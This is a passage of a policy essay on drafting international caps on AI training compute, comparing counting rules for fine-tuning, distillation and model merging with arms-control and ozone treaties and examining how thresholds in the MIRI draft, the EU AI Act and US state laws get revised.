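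A model's architecture, meaning the number and arrangement of its layers, is comparable to a missile's stages and dimensions. Inspectors could read the training code and compare the architecture with that of an earlier version. However, Ho attributes most of the recent progress to better data, so a test based on architecture would miss many of the largest improvements. Unless the test allowed a margin for small changes, it would also classify a model as new because of one extra layer. Developers can also use model expansion, which means enlarging a trained model and continuing to train it. This changes the architecture but keeps much of what the model has learned. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, advise regulators to assume that model expansion saves 20 to 76% of the training computation.

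Changes to training data have no natural unit of measurement. A missile 6% longer than its predecessor exceeds a 5% margin, but replacing 6% of a training set might have no effect or might greatly improve a model's mathematical ability. Developers change their data in almost every run, so a strict rule would classify nearly every model as new.

Capability is closest to what the parties care about. An early version of California's SB 1047, an AI safety bill, covered models likely to perform at least as well as one trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024. This amounts to a limit on effective compute with 2024 as its base year. The final bill, which the governor vetoed, used fixed amounts of FLOP and money instead. Capability is uncertain before training, which led MIRI to choose FLOP, and a treaty that defined its limit by capability would face the same problem.

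### Rules that count added FLOP

The last thing to define is the amount of additional training, for which several rules already exist. In the MIRI draft, any training of a model created before the agreement took effect counts as post-training, and no post-training run may exceed 10²³ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²³ FLOP need approval from inspectors. People may keep using the old models, including those above the cap. Scher and colleagues allow this mainly because developers have openly released the parameters of many of these models, so governments could not stop people from using them, but they could stop large modifications.

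The European Commission set its limit for a different purpose, to determine when a company that modifies another company's model takes on the duties of a provider, the company legally responsible for a model. The AI Act does not specify when this happens. The Commission considers the modifier a provider if the modification used more than a third of the FLOP used to train the original. It expects a change of that size to significantly alter what the model can do or the risk it poses. The modifier must then document the changes and the new data and, if the original model posed systemic risk, assess and reduce the risks of the modified one.

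Exceeding one third is therefore lawful. The rule determines who has duties and does not apply to the original developer's changes. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission expects modifiers to become providers only in exceptional circumstances and notes that the guidelines are not legally binding. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the EU's AI Office later had to answer further questions about when a modification shifts responsibility.

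Pistillo and Villalobos recommend a stricter figure for deciding when the United States should count fine-tuning towards the reporting threshold in President Biden's order. They found that fine-tuning improved performance by a statistically significant amount, about 2%, once it reached 14.4% of the original training computation, so they proposed counting fine-tuning above 15%. The table shows how much additional training each rule allows before it takes effect.

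| Original training (FLOP) | MIRI limit for one run | MIRI limit as a share of the original | European Commission, one third | Pistillo and Villalobos, 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | 10²³ | 100% | 3.3 × 10²² | 1.5 × 10²² |
| 3 × 10²⁴ (DeepSeek-V3) | 10²³ | 3.3% | 10²⁴ | 4.5 × 10²³ |
| 10²⁶ | 10²³ | 0.1% | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ |

The Commission first considered a fixed number, which the draft guidelines put at about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP regardless of the original model's size, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines*. The final guidelines use a proportion because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more computation. Training computation is usually estimated as 6 × parameters × tokens (words or pieces of words), so 10²³ FLOP can train a model with 10 billion parameters on about 1.7 trillion tokens, but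 a model with a trillion parameters on only about 17 billion.

A fixed limit therefore restricts the largest models most, which suits a treaty meant to stop them from improving. A proportional limit would let whoever already had the largest model add the most training. If a treaty adopted the one-third rule as a prohibition, the owner of a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP could add about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 33 times the cap of 10²⁴ for an entirely new model.

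### Four hard cases

The table applies two tests to changes that developers might make. Under the FLOP test, a model is new if it has had more than 10²³ FLOP of additional training. Under the design test, it is new if its architecture or size has changed.

| Change | FLOP test | Design test |
|---|---|---|
| Ten post-training runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP each | New only if inspectors add the runs together | Same model |
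| A small model distilled from a large one | Depends on whether the large model's training counts | New model |
| An average of several models' parameters | Depends on whether the source models' training counts | Same model |
| Better tools around unchanged parameters | Same model | Same model |

The ten post-training runs add up to 9 × 10²³ FLOP, nine times the MIRI limit for a single run. Neither the draft's definitions nor its article on training has an explicit rule for adding runs together, although inspectors would have to approve each run of this size and could refuse. Smaller runs would not need approval, so an undeclared cluster of 16 H100s could add 5 × 10²³ FLOP to an old model in a year through about 50 runs of just under 10²² FLOP each. The largest models would be hard to train in so little memory, but smaller ones would fit. An inspector who learned of the series might argue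 that it was one run, and the owner would answer that each run had a separate purpose.

The Commission's passage on modifications also leaves open whether successive modifications are counted together. Suppose four companies in turn each add 30% to the total training of the version they received. Each company has added less than one third of the training it started with, but the last version has had 2.9 times as much training as the original. SALT II prevented this kind of cumulative growth by measuring every missile against those that existed on one fixed date.

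Existing counting rules give very different totals for distillation. Suppose a developer uses a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP to teach a smaller one, whose own training takes 3 × 10²³. Aguirre would include the larger model's training, which puts the smaller one far over a cap of 10²⁴. Pistillo and Villalobos want regulators to allow for a saving of up to tenfold when developers reuse a model, which would make the total as high as 3 × 10²⁴, also over the cap. The European Commission leaves out the larger model's training but counts the computation spent on generating private training data, including data the developer throws away.

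Generating data can take more compute than the training itself. A model takes roughly two operations per parameter to produce each token. If the larger model has a trillion parameters and generates 100 billion tokens, the Commission's method adds 2 × 10²³ FLOP, and the total of 5 × 10²³ stays under the cap. If the developer generates ten times as many tokens and keeps only the best tenth, the method adds 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the same small model exceeds the cap. But the Commission doesn't count the compute used to generate publicly accessible data, because that data may be indistinguishable from other public material. Under a treaty with the same exception, a developer could avoid having this compute counted by publishing the data before training on it.

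Distillation would be especially damaging to a one-model allowance. Once a party had trained its one large model, it could use that model to train any number of better small ones, each of which would be legal if only its own training counted. The design test would identify the small models as new but could not show how much of their ability came from the large one.

Merging models raises the question of how to count the training they share. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 8 × 10²³ FLOP, makes ten copies, trains each separately with another 9 × 10²² and averages the results. Averaging takes almost no computation, and under the MIRI draft it may not count as a training run, because it involves no search or learning. The Commission would include the training behind the merged parameters, but it does not specify how to treat the shared part. The total is 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the base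 counts once and 8.9 × 10²⁴ if it counts ten times. Both exceed the cap, although no single run did. The lower figure is better because the developer trained the base only once.

Neither test detects improvements that come from better tools. A developer can let an unchanged model search the internet, run programs or make many attempts at a problem. The MIRI draft's whitelist does not cover such techniques. SB 1047 would have treated a copy of a covered model combined with other software as a "derivative" of that model. This would have identified where the system came from but not limited its performance.

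Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a developer can usually replace about 99% of a model's training computation by using 100 to 1,000 times more computation per answer, though only on as many tasks as the developer has chips to run. The nearest equivalent under SALT II was putting a better guidance system in an otherwise unchanged missile, which the treaty also permitted.

### Where the missile analogy breaks down

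American and Soviet observers could estimate a missile's size and weight from its test flights. AI training takes place indoors and requires no public test. A power meter or satellite may show that a data centre is busy, but not what it is training. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would have access to the code and data of each declared run and could obtain copies of the model at intermediate stages, which is far more than the United States knew about the SS-25. But they would learn nothing about runs in facilities they had not found, whereas a country could hardly prepare an ICBM for use without flight-testing it.

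An inspector can also measure a missile's length again years later, but someone who receives a finished model can't tell from it how many FLOP its developer used or whether it learned from a larger model, even though they can count its parameters. An AI rule therefore needs trustworthy records from the beginning of training, and a gap in those records would be difficult to repair.

Missiles take years to build. Russia deployed fewer than four silo-based Topol-Ms a year on average, so the United States could watch the force grow and respond. A developer can copy a finished AI model to another data centre in hours, and its use is then limited mainly by the number of chips available to run it. Under START, a country had to give up old missiles to make room for new ones. That rule would not work for models, because nobody can verify that a government has deleted every copy of an old one. A ceiling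 on the number of models would therefore restrain the parties much less than a ceiling on launchers did.

A more efficient AI training method helps anyone who learns it, including a secret project or a group outside the treaty, and openly released models spread in the same way. Better guidance on Soviet missiles, by contrast, did not make American missiles more accurate. Unrestricted improvement in AI would therefore benefit others besides the parties that agreed to it. A one-model allowance would also restrict little if someone stole or published the model, so the parties would have to protect the model as carefully as they limited its training.

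A single exception could also do more harm under an AI treaty than under an arms treaty. One new missile type could shift the balance between two countries that were already able to destroy each other, and the treaty still limited how many they deployed. Scher and colleagues compare the danger of a single superintelligence to that of a full-scale nuclear war. If a run of 10²⁵ FLOP could produce one, even an allowance of one model per party would be too dangerous. If governments knew that runs of that size were safe, they could raise the cap for everyone. A one-model allowance makes sense mainly if they believe the risk of each run is small but not zero, or if the harm depends on how many developers have such a model, because two runs would then be safer than 50.

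### Baseline dates, margins and counting rules

These differences rule out copying either missile treaty, but some of their drafting methods would still be useful. The easiest to adopt is a baseline date. SALT II used a date seven weeks before its signing. The MIRI draft treats every model created before it takes effect as existing, so developers would have an incentive to finish their largest runs while governments were still negotiating. An earlier date would remove that incentive if models finished after it did not get the same protection. Each party could record a digital fingerprint of its existing models, a short code that changes if anyone alters a parameter. A fingerprint can prove that a model is unchanged, but it can't show how much training separates two versions.

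The AI Act gives providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 until August 2027 to comply, and the European Commission applies this extension to a model's entire life, including later versions. A developer could therefore delay compliance by improving an old model instead of starting a new one. The Soviet government had a similar incentive to present the SS-25 as a version of the SS-13.

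Margins like those in arms treaties would also work for AI if the parties could measure training more precisely than the change they permit. The Commission accepts an estimate if the provider believes that the error is no more than 30% of the reported figure. Suppose a company reports that its modification used 30% as much computation as the original model. If the true figure for the modification is 30% higher than reported and the true figure for the original is 30% lower, the true share is 56%. An error of this size is tolerable for deciding who fills in documents, but not for enforcing a prohibition. With the same 30% error, inspectors could be sure that a run stayed under 10²⁴ FLOP only if the developer reported no more than 7.7 × 10²³.

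START's counting rules may be the most useful precedent. They sometimes attributed more warheads to a missile than it had ever carried, because it appeared large enough to carry more. A treaty could attribute to a distilled model some of the training behind its teacher, even if inspectors could not measure the exact benefit. The parties would also need a common way to count operations. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the number format, while the MIRI draft uses the 16-bit equivalent if that is higher. If one 32-bit operation equals two 16-bit ones, a run of 6 × 10²³ operations in 32-bit format would count as 1.2 × 10²⁴ under MIRI's method and exceed a cap of 10²⁴, but it would stay under the cap by the Commission's method.

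A workable one-model clause would thus need detailed rules as well as the promise of one model. For example, it could treat the allowance as used once a training run passed 10²⁴ FLOP, even if the developer later abandoned the model, so that nobody could train several models and keep the best. All later training would count towards the limit of 10²⁵ FLOP. A model distilled from the large one would be counted at ten times its own training computation, and a merged model would be counted at the combined total for its source models, with shared training counted once. The clause would still need a separate limit on how much computation the model could use in operation, because rules about training would not cover improvements from better tools.

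## Who may change the number and what happens if they disagree

Any limit on training, whether a cap or a detailed one-model clause, contains numbers that will go out of date. Negotiators can require the parties to amend them, let a technical body revise them, or write a formula that recalculates them from measured efficiency. They must also decide what happens when the parties disagree about a change.

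If the United States and China can each veto changes to a training cap, whether the cap stays fixed, falls or rises while they disagree depends on the treaty's default, the rule that applies until both agree to change it. Suppose the cap is 10²⁴ FLOP, and the United States wants to lower it but China does not. If the default is to keep the current number, the cap stays at 10²⁴. If the default is to cut the cap threefold each year, it falls to 3.7 × 10²² after three years of disagreement. If the default is to double the cap each year, it reaches 8 × 10²⁴ in the same time.

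The default also affects which government has to offer something in negotiations. If the limit stays fixed while methods improve, a government that wants more capable models only has to wait, and its rival must offer something in exchange for a cut. If cuts are already scheduled, the government that wants more capable models must make an offer to avoid them.

### An emergency cut under the MIRI draft

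Article III of the draft by Scher and colleagues creates an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, and a technical body led by a Director-General. The technical body proposes changes to the FLOP thresholds. The council acts by consensus, and each member can veto the technical body's decisions, so a change fails if the members disagree. The draft's supporters expect the thresholds to need revision, but they stay fixed by default.

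The one exception is that if delay would pose a security risk, the Director-General may immediately change the FLOP thresholds, the size of cluster that owners must declare, or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

Suppose inspectors find that a model trained with 5 × 10²³ FLOP, using only approved methods, can do much of the work of an AI researcher. The Director-General lowers the training cap from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP the same day. The United States supports the cut but China opposes it, so the lower cap lasts only 30 days. On day 31 the cap returns to 10²⁴, and developers may again train models like the one the inspectors found.

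The United States could still stop them, because inspectors from both countries must approve every monitored run and the draft does not restrict their reasons for refusing. American inspectors could reject every run above 10²³ FLOP, wherever it took place. For declared runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the effective cap is whichever limit the stricter country prefers. China could respond by refusing harmless American runs, so a dispute over one number could halt most monitored training in both countries. The technical body may also pause a whole class of runs for as long as it thinks necessary when monitoring reveals worrying abilities, but China could veto that decision too.

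This fallback does not work for small clusters, because runs below 10²² FLOP need no approval. Suppose the Director-General reduced the limit on undeclared clusters from 16 H100 processors to eight. Without Chinese approval, the limit would return to 16 after 30 days, and American inspectors would have no right to refuse runs on those clusters. The change might lapse before it had any practical effect, since the draft gives governments 120 days to find and declare the larger clusters when the treaty begins.

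The draft leaves several points unclear. China might claim that its general veto lets it cancel an emergency cut on the first day, while the United States would answer that the more specific clause guarantees 30 days. Article III also doesn't prevent the Director-General from reissuing the same cut on day 31, and if repeated orders are lawful, the time limit means little. The Director-General serves a four-year term and can serve a second if the council agrees. Dismissal would presumably also take consensus, so China could not remove the Director-General alone, but it could block reappointment. A Director-General hoping for a second term would therefore have reason to avoid offending either country.

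The emergency power also covers increases. A mistaken increase could have permanent effects, while a mistaken cut delays developers by a month. At the chip speeds MIRI assumes, about 3,900 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 30 days, and the model would still exist after the old cap returned. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve the run, but it would be safer to limit the emergency power to cuts.

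Negotiators could also reverse the default, so that an emergency cut stayed in force until both countries agreed to lift it. China would need American consent to restore the old cap. This would protect better against a real danger, but a Director-General who favoured one country could impose a cut that the other could escape only by leaving the treaty. A longer trial period, such as six months, would at least give both governments time to examine the evidence.

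Scher and his co-authors expect that other powerful countries may join the council, and note that the agreement is most flexible when few parties have to consent to changes. If each member independently had an 80% chance of supporting a necessary cut, both members of a two-member council would approve it 64% of the time, but all five members of a five-member council would approve it only 33% of the time.

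### Amendment and expiry under SALT II

SALT II had no technical body that could change its limits. According to the treaty text published by the American Presidency Project, either party could propose an amendment, but an agreed amendment took effect only through the procedure required for the treaty itself. Both countries had to ratify it under their own constitutions and exchange the ratification documents. In the United States, ratification required a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Allowing each country a second new missile in 1983 would have settled the argument over the SS-25 and made room for Midgetman, but it would have required the consent of a Senate that had never approved the original treaty.

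The Standing Consultative Commission could discuss changes in the strategic situation and consider proposed amendments, but it could not adopt them. This suited two rivals who did not want officials to alter their nuclear forces without political approval. It would work much less well for an AI cap, because training methods might improve several times over before both countries ratified a new number.

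The treaty included one reduction that needed no further vote. The overall limit was 2,400 launchers and bombers when the treaty took effect and 2,250 from 1 January 1981, with the parties given until the end of that year to finish dismantling the excess. Ratification would therefore have approved the later cut as well. An AI treaty could set a whole schedule of caps in the same way, but changing the schedule would take another ratification.

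SALT II was due to expire on 31 December 1985 unless another agreement replaced it sooner. The parties promised to start talks on further limits promptly and to aim for a replacement well before that date. If they failed, all the limits would end together. An end date puts pressure on both sides to negotiate, but it gives the most leverage to the government that expects to do better without a treaty. If an AI cap expired this way, any overhang would also be released at once. Unless the parties renew it, a fixed cap with an end date is therefore a rising cap with a single step, which could be very large.

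Either party could also withdraw on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardized its supreme interests. A similar clause in an AI treaty would limit the effect of any default, since a government that found scheduled cuts intolerable could leave.

### Scheduled cuts and adjustments under the Montreal Protocol

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, agreed in 1987, required each party, in the final step, to cut its consumption of certain chemicals to half the 1986 level. The cut would go ahead unless two-thirds of the parties present and voting, together accounting for at least two-thirds of total consumption, decided otherwise. Countries with slightly more than a third of consumption could therefore keep the cut in place even if all the others opposed it.

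The parties can also change the amounts and dates through a procedure called adjustment. They must first try to reach consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of the parties present and voting can decide. Originally, this majority also had to represent at least half of total consumption. An amendment agreed in 1990, published by UNEP (the United Nations Environment Programme), replaced that condition with a requirement for separate majorities among the developing countries that have special terms under the protocol and among the remaining parties.

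Suppose 80 of these developing countries and 40 other parties vote. A proposal needs at least 80 votes, including at least 41 from the developing countries and 21 from the others. A proposal backed by all 80 developing countries and 20 others would have 100 votes and still fail.

According to the International Environmental Agreements Database's *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*, an adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the depositary (the office that keeps the treaty) notifies them. No country has to ratify it. The parties have used the procedure often, including in 1990, 1992, 1995 and 1997, according to UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol*. Some changes, such as controlling new chemicals, still require a formal amendment. The parties used both procedures at their 1992 meeting in Copenhagen,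 according to the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook*.

An AI treaty could divide its rules in the same way. The parties could change the number of FLOP by adjustment, while a new kind of limit, such as one on computation during use, would need an amendment and ratification.

Even an adjustment can take more than a year. One set adopted on 7 December 1995 took effect on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996). The secretariat must also circulate proposals at least six months before a meeting, so the whole process took at least about 14 months. In that time, AI training methods would become 3.6 times as efficient at the threefold annual rate and about 15 times as efficient at the tenfold rate, so parties to an AI agreement with the same timetable would have to base each cut on a forecast.

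The larger obstacle is that the United States and China might refuse to be bound by a vote they had lost. Weighting votes by computing capacity, as the protocol once weighted them by consumption, would reassure the countries with the most chips. But if a decision needed the support of countries with half of total capacity, a country with more than half of the world's AI chips would have a veto. The protocol's rule for the scheduled cut is easier to adapt. Each power could keep its veto and use it to block any decision to stop or weaken the cuts.

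| Decision | Who must agree | If they do not agree |
|---|---|---|
| SALT II: amend a limit | Both parties, with ratification | The limit stays until the treaty expires |
| MIRI draft: change a threshold | The United States and China | The threshold stays the same |
| MIRI draft: keep an emergency cut after 30 days | The United States and China | The old threshold returns |
| Montreal Protocol: stop the original cut to 50% | Two-thirds of voting parties, with two-thirds of consumption | The cut goes ahead |
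| Montreal Protocol: adjust the schedule | Two-thirds of voting parties, with majorities in both groups | The existing schedule continues |

### How existing laws revise their thresholds

The AI thresholds in current laws trigger duties rather than prohibit training, but they show how officials use a power to revise a number. Changing the EU's AI Act generally takes new legislation, but the European Commission can itself change the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP by adopting a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation (European Commission, 2025). Under Article 97, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. If neither objects, the new number takes effect, whereas silence would end an emergency cut under the MIRI draft.

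The Act does not specify whether the threshold should rise or fall. Article 51, as reproduced by DATUREX (2024), a data protection firm, requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, in light of developments such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it. But the European Commission says it may update the threshold to keep singling out the most advanced models, which is a reason to raise it as the largest runs grow. The Commission could also add further thresholds.

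France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local companies, Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025). Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision together with a way for companies to rebut the presumption. The Commission planned to brief member states in September 2025. In February 2026 a review of the threshold was among its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April the Commission had still not committed to an update, although tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026).

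The number apparently did not change in 2026. The Act's text at artificialintelligenceact.eu still gave 10²⁵ FLOP in September, after the July amendments. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes discussions on 23 November about evaluations, cyber risks and loss of control, but does not mention a new threshold. The Commission can act without unanimity among the member states, so a veto does not explain the delay. Officials may be reluctant to use their power to revise the number quickly.

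The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities, number of users or access to tools. That could cover an efficient model that falls below the threshold. But in 2026 the Commission gave low priority to developing the criteria for such designations, according to an internal document described in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

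California's SB 53, a frontier AI transparency law signed in 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. The state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definition. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, and only the legislature can adopt them. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on the same day, also puts 10²⁶ in the statute, so changing the number would normally take another bill. In both states, as in the EU, the existing number stays in force if nobody acts.

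### Formulas and discretion

A formula would avoid the delay seen in Brussels. The treaty could set the cap at C(0) divided by measured efficiency, and a secretariat would publish the result each year. Companies could lobby only when governments negotiated or revised the formula. Governments might also accept a neutral rule more readily before they knew which of them would benefit.

Much of the argument would then be about the measurement. Developers who wanted a higher cap could understate their progress, for instance by exaggerating how much computation a model had taken. If a company reported 3 × 10²³ FLOP for a run that used 10²³, its methods would appear a third as efficient as they were, and a formula that relied on that model would set the cap three times too high. This is a practical concern, since the EU's most demanding duties already depend on what providers declare. An open letter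 summarized by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* urges the EU to develop the capacity to verify providers' claims about compute use and evaluation results.

Other developers might want the cap to fall. If a treaty let developers keep their existing models, a low cap would benefit a company with a powerful old model by keeping competitors from catching up. The company could distil a small model from the old one and submit it as evidence of a large gain in efficiency. The formula would need to count some of the old model's training, or it would lower the cap in response to an advance that nobody could repeat from scratch.

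Honest errors can accumulate too. If officials overestimate the annual gain in efficiency by 30% every year, and the formula starts each year from the previous year's cap, the cap will be about 73% too low after five years. If officials instead measure total progress since the treaty began and overestimate that total by 30%, the cap will be only about 23% too low. But officials would struggle to keep measuring from the same starting point, because models soon score near the maximum on any one benchmark. After that, the benchmark would no longer show progress, and a cap tied to it would stop falling. Someone would have to choose a new test and decide how its scores related to the old ones.

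A rule that let the cap fall but never rise would create another bias. Suppose true efficiency stays at 1 for four years, while the measurements are 0.9, 1.3, 1.0 and 0.8. The second measurement would cut the cap by 23%, and the later ones could not restore it. Averaging several years would reduce such errors but also delay the response to a real advance.

Officials with discretion can ignore a suspicious result or respond to a danger that the index does not measure. They can also yield to industry, wait for better evidence or avoid a decision that would anger a powerful government. If the cap stays the same unless officials act, these last three choices leave it unchanged.

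A treaty could combine the two by giving officials discretion within limits and making a cut the default. For example, the cap could fall threefold each year unless the technical body chose another factor between two and ten, and only the United States and China together could suspend the cuts. After three years, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would have fallen to between 1.25 × 10²³ and 10²¹, or to 3.7 × 10²² if the technical body never reached a decision. Lobbyists could still press for the smallest cut, but if they blocked a decision, the cap would still fall threefold.
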